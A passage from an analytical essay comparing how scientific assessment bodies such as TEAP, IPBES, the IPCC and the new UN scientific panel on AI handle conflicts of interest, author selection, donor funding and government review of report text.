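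If a conflict comes to light, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it between them. They can consult an advisory body of three people who hold office in the treaty's meetings, and TEAP can ask for an outside mediator. If that fails, three-quarters of the other TEAP members can vote to recuse their colleague, either from both discussion and decisions or only from decisions. A fully recused member may still answer the panel's questions.

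The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes each member's declaration. Bella Maranion, a TEAP co-chair, declares that she works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency and has a role in the American transition away from ozone-depleting substances. The Secretariat also publishes declarations for temporary task forces, such as the one that estimates how much money the Multilateral Fund needs. A delegate who distrusts a finding can therefore look up who wrote it and who they work for.

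The final vote is the weak point. On a panel of 20, recusing a member requires the votes of 15 of the other 19, so five sympathetic colleagues can prevent it. The guidelines probably depend more on publicity and on members' willingness to step aside than on the power to remove them.

### How IPBES selects its authors

At IPBES, governments have less control over which individuals are chosen. Governments and organisations nominate candidates, but the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel chooses among them. According to the IPBES application guide, each candidate submits a curriculum vitae and a conflict-of-interest form online, and the nominating government or organisation then confirms the nomination.

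IPBES's procedures limit authors nominated by organisations to 20 per cent of those selected, so governments nominate most authors. The selectors must also balance regions, disciplines, gender and types of knowledge, but authors, unlike members of the expert panel, are not subject to fixed regional quotas.

According to IPBES's *Experts*, a list of everyone who worked on the pollination assessment, organisations nominated 15 of the chairs and authors, or about 24 per cent, and governments nominated the rest. But five of the 15 came through public research institutes in Indonesia and South Africa.

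The chapter on indigenous and local knowledge had ten authors, all of whom worked at universities or research institutes. People who hold such knowledge therefore contributed mainly in other ways, including through a workshop that IPBES convened in Panama in December 2014. Their contributions gave the authors a wider range of evidence, but the authors decided how to use it. A beekeeping community that disliked the result could comment on it but had no author to argue its case.

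### The dispute over pesticide company employees

The names of the pollination assessment's authors became public in 2014. Two of them worked for agrochemical companies, one for Bayer and the other for Syngenta. Both companies made neonicotinoids, the insecticides whose effect on bees was the most contentious question before the assessment. CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association, had nominated both authors. The Syngenta scientist was a lead author of the chapter on the causes of pollinator decline, including pesticides.

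Many scientists saw a conflict of interest that threatened the credibility of IPBES's first assessment, while others defended the choice. There is a reasonable case for it. Pesticide companies carry out or pay for many of the safety tests on their own products, and their scientists know how those tests work. The two employees were also a small minority of the ten people who wrote the chapter on causes, and none of the four coordinating lead authors in charge of it came from industry.

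Anne Larigauderie, the executive secretary of IPBES, answered the critics in a letter in *Nature* (Larigauderie 2015, *Pollinator assessment*). The Plenary met in Bonn the same month and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy requires candidates to disclose their interests before selection and sets up a committee to review conflicts. Both company scientists are still listed as authors, so IPBES dealt with the problem through disclosure and review rather than by excluding industry.

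In the published assessment, the authors reported that neonicotinoids harm wild bees under field conditions, so the assessment does not appear to favor the industry. The appointments may still have done harm, because nobody knows what the chapter's conclusions would have been without them. But credibility depends on what users think, and IPBES had to defend its authors more than a year before it had any findings.

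Industry experts have served on TEAP for decades, but two industry experts on IPBES's pollination assessment caused serious trouble. One difference is that TEAP's engineers mostly advised on how to replace chemicals that governments had already decided to phase out, whereas the pollination authors were assessing whether a product was harmful, and the answer could lead governments to restrict it. Another is that a government nominates every industry engineer on TEAP, while the two pollination authors were nominated only by their own trade association. IPBES also made the problem worse by choosing the authors before it adopted its full conflict-of-interest policy.

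### How the UN chose 40 AI experts

The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and says it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 40 names for the 40 seats, so the General Assembly could accept or reject the list but had no extra candidates to choose from.

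The resolution requires expertise in AI or a related field, a balance of regions and of women and men, and "due consideration" for government nominees. It bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The UN's June 2025 draft limited only nationality, and the July draft limited only affiliation. The July draft also dropped the reference to government nominations, which the final version restored.

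The limit on nationality stops the largest countries from filling the panel, and the limit on affiliation does the same for any one company or university. Neither limits the total number of members from industry, so twenty technology companies could in principle have had two employees each on the panel.

Ukraine objected to one of the members, and an American representative, quoted in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel. The American complaint has some basis, because the UN gives its criteria but doesn't explain how the three agencies weighed them. At IPBES, a panel of scientists from all regions makes the selection. UN officials chose the AI panel, and some of their agencies have AI programmes that its findings could affect.

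The resulting panel is diverse by gender and nationality. It has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. About half of the members come from developing countries, which is close to the balance the parties want for TEAP.

Nationality is a poor guide to where people work, however. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, the Senegalese and Latvian members teach at Princeton, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis. At least seven members have their main posts at American institutions, though only two are listed as American. Members who work abroad may still know a great deal about AI in their home countries. But a government that wants experts with daily experience of poor computing infrastructure or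 unsupported languages would learn more from where members work than from their nationality.

All 40 terms also run for the same three years. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have to consider continuity and turnover when they appoint TEAP members. The resolution on the AI panel doesn't stagger the terms or mention reappointment, so the panel could lose all its experience at once in 2029.

### Company and government ties on the AI panel

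Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four panel members whose primary posts are at big American technology companies, one each at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. One co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and another founded Alibaba's cloud business before becoming director of a Chinese research laboratory. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

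Members' ties to governments have attracted less comment. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy, and the member from Sberbank also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. TEAP's guidelines treat advising a government on carrying out the treaty as an interest to declare. The resolution on the AI panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and during their term, which is less specific but broad enough to cover government roles.

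However, the resolution has no rule on publishing these disclosures and no recusal procedure. At a briefing in June 2026, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice when many members had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations from accessing the panel's internal discussions. This account relies on an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

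Bengio had already described a working method that makes the EU's question harder to answer. Members ranked and chose their own working groups, and everyone had full access to all seven groups' drafts and meetings. This is a sensible way to avoid overlap in a report that the panel had to write in a few months, but it also means that an employee of one AI company could read early drafts about its competitors. At TEAP, members with a conflict can lose access to the discussion, and the code of conduct forbids members to profit from non-public information they obtain through their work.

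The panel's first thematic brief dealt with OpenAI, which competes with Google DeepMind and Meta and has Microsoft as a major investor. Under TEAP's guidelines, the panel members who work for those three companies would have had to consider stepping aside. They may have done so, but the public cannot tell without published declarations or recusals.

### The secretariat and the donors

According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for money and mandates in this field, so governments did not want UN ODET to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice, UN ODET coordinates the secretariat, though other agencies contribute staff. UN ODET also helped review the candidates, and its staff raise the panel's money.

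The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has tried to keep the writing separate from administration. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report*, they answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. They also have to share what they produce within the secretariat. The stated arrangement for drafting staff does not cover the secretariat's nine rapporteurs, who come from bodies that include UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office.

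The UN General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the work within existing resources and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation funded from the fortune of eBay's founder. The secretariat acknowledges the panel could not have done its work without these donors. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings like the one in Madrid that April.

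The resolution on the AI panel has no ban on earmarked contributions like the one at IPBES.

### The AI Policy Lab's criticism

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). They accept that members serve in a personal capacity and that the panel names its donors. But they object that the panel does not publish the amounts donated, any conditions attached, the split between money and in-kind help, or declarations of members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

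The panel's main stated safeguard is legal. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a status for people who work for the UN without being staff, and they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The table compares the safeguards with the changes that Tucker and colleagues propose.

| Concern | Safeguard in place | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
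| Members' private interests | Members disclose them at nomination and during their term | Publish each member's declaration; set up a standing committee and recusal rules |
| Donors | The panel names them | Publish amounts and conditions; pool or ring-fence the money |
| Secretariat | It does not direct the science; drafting staff answer to the panel on content | Separate the scientific work from UN ODET, which has its own policy mandate |
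| Outside influence on priorities | Members accept no instructions; the UN does not review findings | Publish how the panel selects and ranks its subjects |

The proposals on members' interests are the strongest, because other bodies already do most of what is proposed. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues do not discuss TEAP, which publishes individual members' declarations, uses recusal, and has recruited experts under those rules since 2012. So the worry that publication would scare good people away is at least not a decisive objection.

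Tucker and colleagues also declare their own interests. Dignum sat on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund the lab's work, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures take a few lines and help readers judge the argument.

Four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. A donor's investment is a much weaker tie than a member's salary, and it doesn't show that anybody changed a finding. But a panel that publishes only its donors' names leaves journalists to find out what those donors have invested in, and their reports may look like an exposure even if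 the donors' influence was negligible.

Three of the same researchers later criticised the brief itself. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and put too little weight on legal liability. They also criticise the panel's "structural opacity".

If they are right about the emphasis, the members' backgrounds are a simpler and more likely explanation than company money. Most members are computer scientists, who tend to look for technical causes. Company money would not easily explain a brief that discusses civil liability, attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and reaches conclusions that were bad publicity for the industry. Conflict-of-interest rules would not change the members' outlook. TEAP's guidelines deal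 with such differences by balancing the membership, so the remedy would be to appoint more experts in law, safety regulation and the behaviour of companies.

### The AI Safety Report's chair-led model

The AI Safety Report avoids most of the bargaining over who becomes an author, because governments nominate only its advisers and no assembly votes on the list. The chair can therefore recruit quickly and find a specialist when a new subject comes up.

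The drawback of a chair-led report is that much depends on one person's judgement and reputation. On a panel of 40, colleagues can outvote a member with an unusual view or an awkward interest. In a chair-led report, the chair decides, and under the UK government's procedures an adviser who disagrees can at most have the dissent noted. The chair's interests therefore need closer attention than an ordinary member's. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. TEAP's list of interests includes unpaid posts, so a TEAP member would probably have to declare such a position.

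### Does frontier expertise require industry ties?

The usual argument for including company employees is that only they understand the most advanced AI systems. Companies train these systems, which few universities can afford to do, and hold much of the data about how the systems behave. An assessment without industry experts might therefore be independent but badly informed.

The membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is evidence against the strong version of this argument. Most of its members work at universities or public institutes, and many are leading researchers. For its brief on the OpenAI incident, the panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The panel depended on the two companies for information, but none of its members worked for either.

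Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, so many academics have received grants, consulting work or computing time from companies. The Salesforce employee on the panel is also a professor at Stanford. Barring company employees would remove four to six members but leave most of these other ties in place. If the rule covered any tie to industry, it might exclude a large share of the people who can read the technical literature critically. Disclosure has to cover academics too, as it does at TEAP, where the interests to be disclosed include research grants.

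Company employees may also contribute less than the argument assumes. They can explain how engineers train and test a model, which is useful and often missing from published papers. But their employer's confidentiality rules will usually stop them from sharing unpublished results, leaving the panel with their general judgement.

The comparison with TEAP's engineers is also weaker than it looks. Companies that used CFCs wanted substitutes because governments had set a date for phasing out CFCs. No treaty sets such a date for any kind of AI system, and a finding that advanced models are dangerous could cost their developers a lot. In that respect, a developer's employee on the AI panel is closer to the Bayer and Syngenta scientists than to an electronics engineer on TEAP. A better equivalent of the electronics engineer might be somebody who runs AI systems for a hospital or a bank, since organisations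 that depend on a product have good reason to want its faults known.

In its 2025 white paper, the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative proposed keeping most industry input outside the panel. An advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that deploy AI would report on new risks and trends, and a second council would do the same for civil society. Each working group could still include up to three experts with industry ties, which would allow as many as 21 across the panel's seven groups.

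The separate council is the better half of the proposal because it gives the panel access to practical knowledge without giving companies a say in the conclusions. Individual employees could still serve on the panel under rules like TEAP's. But under the rule on confidential interests, an employee who could not reveal what the company was working on would have to miss every discussion of related topics, and those are probably the discussions the panel wanted the employee for. The panel could get most of the benefit by inviting that person to answer questions and then leave, which TEAP's rules already allow.

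## Government review of the text

Conflict-of-interest rules cover the people who write an assessment, but governments can also change the text after its authors have finished a draft. How much they can change depends on the kind of review.

Comment is the weakest form of government review. Governments can send written remarks on any part of a draft report, and the authors have to consider them but may leave the text as it is. Acceptance applies to the full technical report, which may run to more than a thousand pages. Member governments agree in plenary that the report gives a comprehensive and balanced view of the subject, without discussing individual sentences. Line-by-line approval applies only to the summary for policymakers. Delegates go through it with the authors in the room and must reach general agreement on every sentence.

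IPBES and the IPCC use all three forms of government review. The AI Safety Report lets governments comment through the advisers they nominate. The resolution on the UN AI Panel provides for none. Approval of the summary probably has the most effect on what the outside world learns, since few ministers read further.

### How an ozone report reaches the parties

SAP publishes its reports without asking governments to agree to the wording. For the 2018 report, outside experts reviewed the draft chapters in writing, and the authors revised them. That July, the lead authors and a group of reviewers met in Les Diablerets, Switzerland, went through the remaining comments and finished the executive summary. Many of these scientists worked for governments, including two of the panel's four co-chairs, who came from the US agencies NASA and NOAA. But they took part as experts, and no delegation had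 a vote.

Some governments might have liked to change the 2018 report's finding on CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The parties had agreed to end production by 2010, but atmospheric measurements showed emissions rising after 2012, so somebody was probably making the chemical in breach of the treaty. According to the executive summary, emissions from eastern Asia had increased, but the region's share of the global rise was not well known, and nobody had yet identified the country or countries responsible.

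The summary was ready for the Meeting of the Parties in Quito that November. Delegates could not reopen the text, so they responded with a decision asking SAP for more information on the emissions and TEAP for possible sources. Under line-by-line approval, a single delegation could have blocked the reference to eastern Asia until the authors agreed to vaguer wording.

Governments discuss TEAP's reports in the middle of the year, at a working group open to all the parties. Delegates question the experts there and can ask for a supplementary report. Under TEAP's terms of reference, members of the public may also comment on a committee's report, and the committee's co-chairs have to reply.

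Governments can leave the ozone panels' wording alone because they have so much control over the rest of the process. They write the questions beforehand, and nothing in a report binds them until they adopt a decision. Most SAP findings also concern the atmosphere and don't single out a country, which makes the CFC-11 case unusual. The ozone panels are therefore good evidence that governments will act on a text they never approved, but only for governments that had already promised to act.

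### From draft to plenary at IPBES

IPBES set out its review procedure in decision IPBES-3/3, which the Plenary adopted in Bonn in January 2015. Under the standard procedure, the authors first send draft chapters to outside experts. After revising the chapters and writing a first draft of the summary for policymakers, the authors send both to governments and experts for a second review. Review editors, who are separate from the authors, check that the authors have considered every comment. Governments receive the final drafts before the session at which the Plenary accepts the chapters and approves the summary.

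The authors are responsible for the chapters, and the summary must be consistent with them, so a delegate should not be able to insert a claim that the chapters don't support. However, once the Plenary has approved the summary, the authors may change the chapters where necessary to match it. This rule is meant to keep the two documents consistent, but it also gives the negotiated summary some influence over the chapters, which are not negotiated.

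The best-known product of this procedure is the global assessment of 2019. Delegates from IPBES's 132 member governments approved its summary at a session in Paris from 29 April to 4 May. The news agency AFP had obtained the draft summary shortly beforehand, so some of the wording can be compared. In the draft that AFP reported, half a million to a million species were "projected to be threatened with extinction, many within decades", whereas in the approved version around one million species "already face extinction". The description of three-quarters of the land surface changed from "severely altered" to "significantly altered".

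One statement became stronger and the other slightly weaker. The comparison doesn't show who asked for each change, and authors often revise their own text in response to late comments. But it is some evidence against the idea that approval always weakens a summary. The estimate of one million species, which newspapers around the world put in their headlines, also stayed in the text after a week of negotiation.

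### The country groups removed in 2014

The IPCC had a much worse experience in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of its report on mitigation (ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions). The authors had prepared figures that sorted countries into four income groups and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions had come from the upper-middle-income group, which included China.

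Several developing countries objected to the figures that grouped countries by income. The 1992 climate treaty instead divided the world into a list of developed countries with extra obligations and everybody else. Governments were preparing to negotiate a new agreement in Paris the following year, and a grouping by income could have become an argument for giving some developing countries new obligations. Approval needs consensus, so the figures were removed from the summary, along with most of the text that relied on the same groups. They remained in the underlying report, including its longer technical summary.

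Three articles in *Science* that July offered different lessons. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014), who had worked on the report, argued in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* that the way researchers group countries deserves much more careful study. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), also IPCC authors, thought in *Political implications of data presentation* that the governments' objection had merit. Even a neutral-looking category such as income is a choice, and a different choice makes different countries look responsible. They wanted authors to anticipate such disputes while drafting. Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the report, and Minx (2014) defended the approval process in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values*. They compared scientists to mapmakers who show policymakers the possible routes and let them choose.

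Dubash and colleagues are right that choosing the groups involved a value judgement. Still, readers of the summary would have learned more from two figures, one using the income groups and one using the treaty's lists, than they did with the figures removed. Governments had little reason to work out such a solution at the end of an exhausting week, because the rules let any determined delegation insist on leaving the material out.

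Governments cut text as well as figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, later wrote on a blog that they had removed almost 75 per cent of the corresponding section of the summary. By his account, delegates cut whatever made any one government uncomfortable. He suggested the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The cuts again did not affect the chapter itself.

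### Do governments own what they approve?

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments will find it hard to dismiss a text they have agreed to. Some good evidence supports this. When governments adopted new global biodiversity targets in Montreal in December 2022, they quoted the IPBES sentence about one million species in the agreement. They did not have to argue about the number again, since most had already approved it in Paris.

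The IPCC's record is less encouraging. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of its special report on 1.5 °C of global warming. When the IPCC accepted the full report, the American delegation stated that acceptance did not mean the United States endorsed the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was withdrawing from both the IPCC and IPBES, after years of approving their summaries line by line.

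Approval therefore seems to help governments that already intend to cooperate, by giving them agreed sentences to build on. It does little to constrain a government whose interests or leaders have changed. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the governments whose agreement would matter most also have the strongest reasons to change their minds.

### What survives approval

Defenders of approval also argue that it preserves the substance of the text. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) tests this by comparing drafts of IPCC summaries with the versions that governments approved. The summaries generally got longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent assessments, as authors and governments added detail and explanation. Passages got shorter where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could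 not agree. The comparison showed no general loss of readability.

A summary can grow longer and still lose important content, for example by gaining ten harmless examples and losing one awkward comparison. Still, the pattern fits what happened in Berlin and Paris. Approval weakens findings about nature only slightly, even alarming ones, but it does more to weaken findings that compare countries or judge governments' actions. Consensus rules make this likely, because deletion is often the only outcome that no delegation opposes.

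Mach and colleagues followed one summary through every stage and found that most of the revisions came before the approval session. The summary's authors made these changes after receiving written comments from governments, mainly to improve clarity and scientific rigour. In the session, governments focused more on policy relevance and on which examples to include. The study covered only one summary, but it suggests that written comments alone could provide much of the benefit of government review.

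The last premise is that the delay is acceptable. That may be true for biodiversity, but the UN AI Panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first report, which would not have left enough time for IPBES's two written reviews, let alone a plenary.

### Why the UN AI Panel has no plenary

Developing countries asked at the start for a plenary of government representatives. In a statement to the UN consultations in February 2025, the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, supported a model "akin to the IPCC", in which member states would also elect a bureau and independent experts would staff the working groups. In March the Group of 77 argued that balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility required several tiers, with defined roles for states and scientists. It also wanted member states to elect the bureau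 without a separate selection committee.

Neither statement mentions line-by-line approval, but asking for the IPCC's structure means asking for a plenary that could approve text. Developing countries knew from Berlin that they could use that power to delete figures. They also had another reason to want a plenary. Most of them have few scientists at the leading AI laboratories, so a seat in a plenary would have been their most reliable way to influence the panel.

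The diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain who ran the negotiations did not adopt this model. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, their first full text, on 19 March, proposed two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the panel's output, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee. The advisers would serve in a personal capacity, so their committee would not be a plenary of states. Some civil-society groups still called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance" and found the relationship between the two committees unclear, in the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19.

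The May draft came closer to what the Group of 77 wanted. It proposed a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year. As CADE describes it, this plenary could discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. It had no stated power to accept a report or approve a summary, so even this draft only let governments comment.

Three weeks later, a new draft replaced the plenary with one "interactive dialogue" a year between the UN General Assembly and the panel, held to hear views. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates this draft to 4 June and notes that it was the first to include independence among the panel's guiding principles. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, reported on 17 June that the Group of 77 and China were not in a position to support the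 draft, and that their stance centred on the primacy of member states. The final resolution gave governments up to two dialogues a year but did not restore the plenary.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the group, says it wanted only a modest channel for government guidance and that richer countries opposed this channel. The proposal was far from the IPCC model the group had put forward in February. Oweke also writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that there was much wider agreement on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies than on keeping it independent of states.

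The richer countries' position is understandable after Berlin. Governments that fund AI companies, regulate them and buy their products would have had many reasons to negotiate over a summary. But developing countries lost the say they had wanted in the panel's work. The EU has remained firmly opposed to their position. In the *EU Statement* published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, it told the co-chairs that it highly values the panel's independence.

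### Writing the rules from scratch

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary also adopts the rules of procedure, which cover conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and how the body takes decisions, and the bureau administers them. Because the UN AI Panel was set up without a plenary, it inherited no such rules. As Oweke points out, its co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to work out the procedures as well as administer them.

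At the General Assembly's briefing in June 2026, which UN Transcripts recorded, the co-chairs described some of the arrangements the panel had improvised. Each working group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. All 40 members could raise problems at a weekly meeting. After the retreat in Madrid, the panel added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could attend the editorial group's meetings.

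These are reasonable arrangements for a group that had to start writing at once, but they are all internal. Bengio's account of the drafting included no round of outside peer review, and he told governments that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders. SAP also publishes without government approval, but only after many scientists who did not write the report have examined it. The UN AI Panel seems to have started with neither government approval nor outside peer review. Peer review would do more for its credibility than government approval, and states would have no reason to fear it.

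Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem and say it is unclear whether governments filter the AI panel's reports in a similar way. The resolution contains no approval step, so on paper they do not. Tucker and colleagues also ask for a published account of how the panel treats evidence and expert feedback and what it counts as consensus. The lack of such an account is the more serious gap. Anybody can look up the procedure that an IPBES report went through, whereas the main public source on the AI panel's procedure is two speeches.

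A panel can also produce cautious text without governments taking part. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that consensus among 40 scientists has a drawback because "you build toward the center", and described the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. This is encouraging, but people who serve in a personal capacity can agree on a sentence that their governments would dispute.

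### A council that could amend the report

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) sought a middle position between the IPCC's plenary and no government role. Their Oxford Martin School white paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to the March draft and also proposed an industry council. They accepted the draft's expert committee but wanted to replace its advisory committee of individuals with a council of 40 states.

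The General Assembly would elect these states for three-year terms. Each UN region would have three or four reserved seats, and the remaining seats would be open to any country. By custom, the Assembly would always elect the leading AI countries, because Morse and colleagues think a report without them would lack credibility. The council would approve the list of experts and the annual report, and possibly the budget.

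The voting rules are the most original part of the proposal. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A single state could record its disagreement with a sentence in a footnote, much as it can attach a reservation when it joins a treaty. Approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds vote, though the council would aim for consensus. Shorter reports on urgent subjects would not go to the council, so the experts could publish them quickly.

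Morse and colleagues cite precedents from other technical fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board that approves safety standards, and the International Civil Aviation Organization has an elected council of 36 states that appoints an expert commission. They also note that the UN General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on important questions. These are precedents for a small council governing a technical subject, but weaker ones for amending an assessment. A safety standard is a decision about what people should do, which governments have every right to make, but a majority vote can't determine whether a statement about what AI systems can do is true.

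The proposal would have solved the IPCC's problem in Berlin. Even ten delegations could not have removed the country groups. They could have added footnotes, and readers would have seen both the figures and the names of the governments that disliked them. A footnote also has a drawback for the objecting government, because it makes the objection public.

However, under the white paper's rules, the council could "overrule" the expert committee by a two-thirds majority and put its own sentence into the report, which no IPBES or IPCC plenary can do. Governments in those plenaries can block a sentence, but the authors can refuse a replacement that contradicts the chapters. The proposed rules would also apply to the comprehensive report, whereas IPBES limits line-by-line negotiation to a summary and leaves the full findings in the chapters.

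A two-thirds majority may be easier to reach than it sounds. On a council of 40, it takes 27 votes. The Group of 77 has 134 members, about 69 per cent of the UN's membership, so it would hold about 28 seats if the council mirrored that membership. Reserved seats for each region and the custom of including leading AI countries would probably reduce that number somewhat. The group's members also disagree on many issues and would rarely vote as a bloc on a technical finding, but they might do so on a question such as who is responsible for global inequality in AI.

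Blocking the whole report would be even easier. If the rule requires two-thirds of all 40 members, 14 states could withhold approval, and the white paper does not explain what would happen to a report that failed. One simple fix would be to publish the experts' version with the votes attached. Another would be to let the council add footnotes but not change the text. That would give up some of the political ownership that Morse and colleagues wanted, but the evidence from Katowice suggests they had less of it to gain than they hoped.

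### One finding under four procedures

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states in the summary of its first report that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. This statement is useful for testing the review procedures because it is factual, names two rival powers and has consequences for everybody else. According to the body of the report, American institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and all other countries together produced 13. The United States and China therefore accounted for about 88 per cent of the total.

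Under SAP's procedure, the sentence would go to outside reviewers. A good reviewer would probably notice that a "notable" model is not the same as a "leading general-purpose" one, and that 88 per cent may or may not be "almost all". The authors could respond by defining "leading" or by giving the numbers in the summary, and would then publish. No delegation could change the sentence. The American and Chinese delegations would hear the finding at the same time as the other parties, who could then ask the experts to look at, for example, why so few models come from elsewhere.

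At IPBES, governments would comment along with the same reviewers. Some government comments would improve the text by raising fair points that 40 experts could overlook. France might point out that it has model developers too, and a country that hosts a foreign company's laboratory might ask whether "companies in the United States" refers to where companies have their headquarters or where people do the work.

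The plenary would be harder to predict. The United States might object if the sentence appeared next to warnings about concentrated power. China might object to being grouped with the United States, since the panel estimates that China's share of computing power in the largest AI clusters is a fifth of the American share. Other governments might want to add that the concentration leaves them dependent on foreign suppliers. Delegates could well settle on "a small number of countries", which the panel already uses later in the same sentence, about the supply chain for AI chips. The numbers would remain in the chapter, as the income groups did in 2014, but most readers of the summary would not see them.

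Under the council that Morse and colleagues proposed, the original sentence would probably survive. Neither country could remove it without 26 other votes, and most other members would have no reason to protect either of them. A government that objected could only add a footnote. The larger risk is that a majority would add to the sentence, for example by stating that the concentration is unjust. Many people would agree with that political judgement, but the document is supposed to contain scientific ones.

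In reality, the panel's members agreed on the sentence among themselves and published it on 1 July 2026. Two of them are American and two are Chinese. Under the report's disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus and members don't have to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether any of these four had doubts about this one. No government has agreed to it either. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States was among those that objected, so its government can treat the finding as the opinion of the panel's 40 members.

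Even without a plenary, the report is not entirely free of diplomacy. In the section with the model counts, the panel lists companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain, placing NVIDIA in the United States, ASML in Europe and the chipmaker TSMC in "East Asia". TSMC is Taiwanese, and the UN does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The wording may simply follow UN editorial practice, but a minister who wants to know how a conflict over Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips would need the more precise location.

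Approval would add little to a finding like the one about American and Chinese companies, because anybody can check the counts and a government that disputes them can publish its own. Approval might be worth more for a judgement that is harder to check, such as the panel's warning that concentrated AI capabilities could enable authoritarian capture, but that is also the kind of sentence a plenary would be most likely to delete. If the panel instead sent its drafts to every government for written comment and published its replies, the American and Chinese governments could both put their objections on record, but neither could delete the warning.

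## Reporting uncertainty and disagreement

Publishing governments' objections would show readers where states disagree with the experts. The experts also disagree with each other, and a report can leave a minister unsure for several reasons.

Sometimes the evidence is thin. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. In other cases, the evidence conflicts. Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely, which the panel attributes to different assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. Experts can also accept the same studies but disagree about values or framing, as in the IPBES dispute over "nature's contributions to people".

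Different kinds of uncertainty and disagreement call for different responses. More studies would help resolve the uncertainty about biological weapons. Resolving the disagreement between the economic forecasts requires finding out which assumptions are right, and more forecasts built on the old assumptions wouldn't help much. No study can settle whether to call a forest a provider of services.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a similar distinction between missing data and unresolved conceptual disagreement. It finds that researchers studying catastrophic AI risk usually leave uncertainty implicit. They discuss it in prose or describe several scenarios, even where experts dispute both how a catastrophe would unfold and which numbers to use in modeling it. Readers then can't easily tell which kind of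 uncertainty is involved.

### Three explanations for the ozone hole

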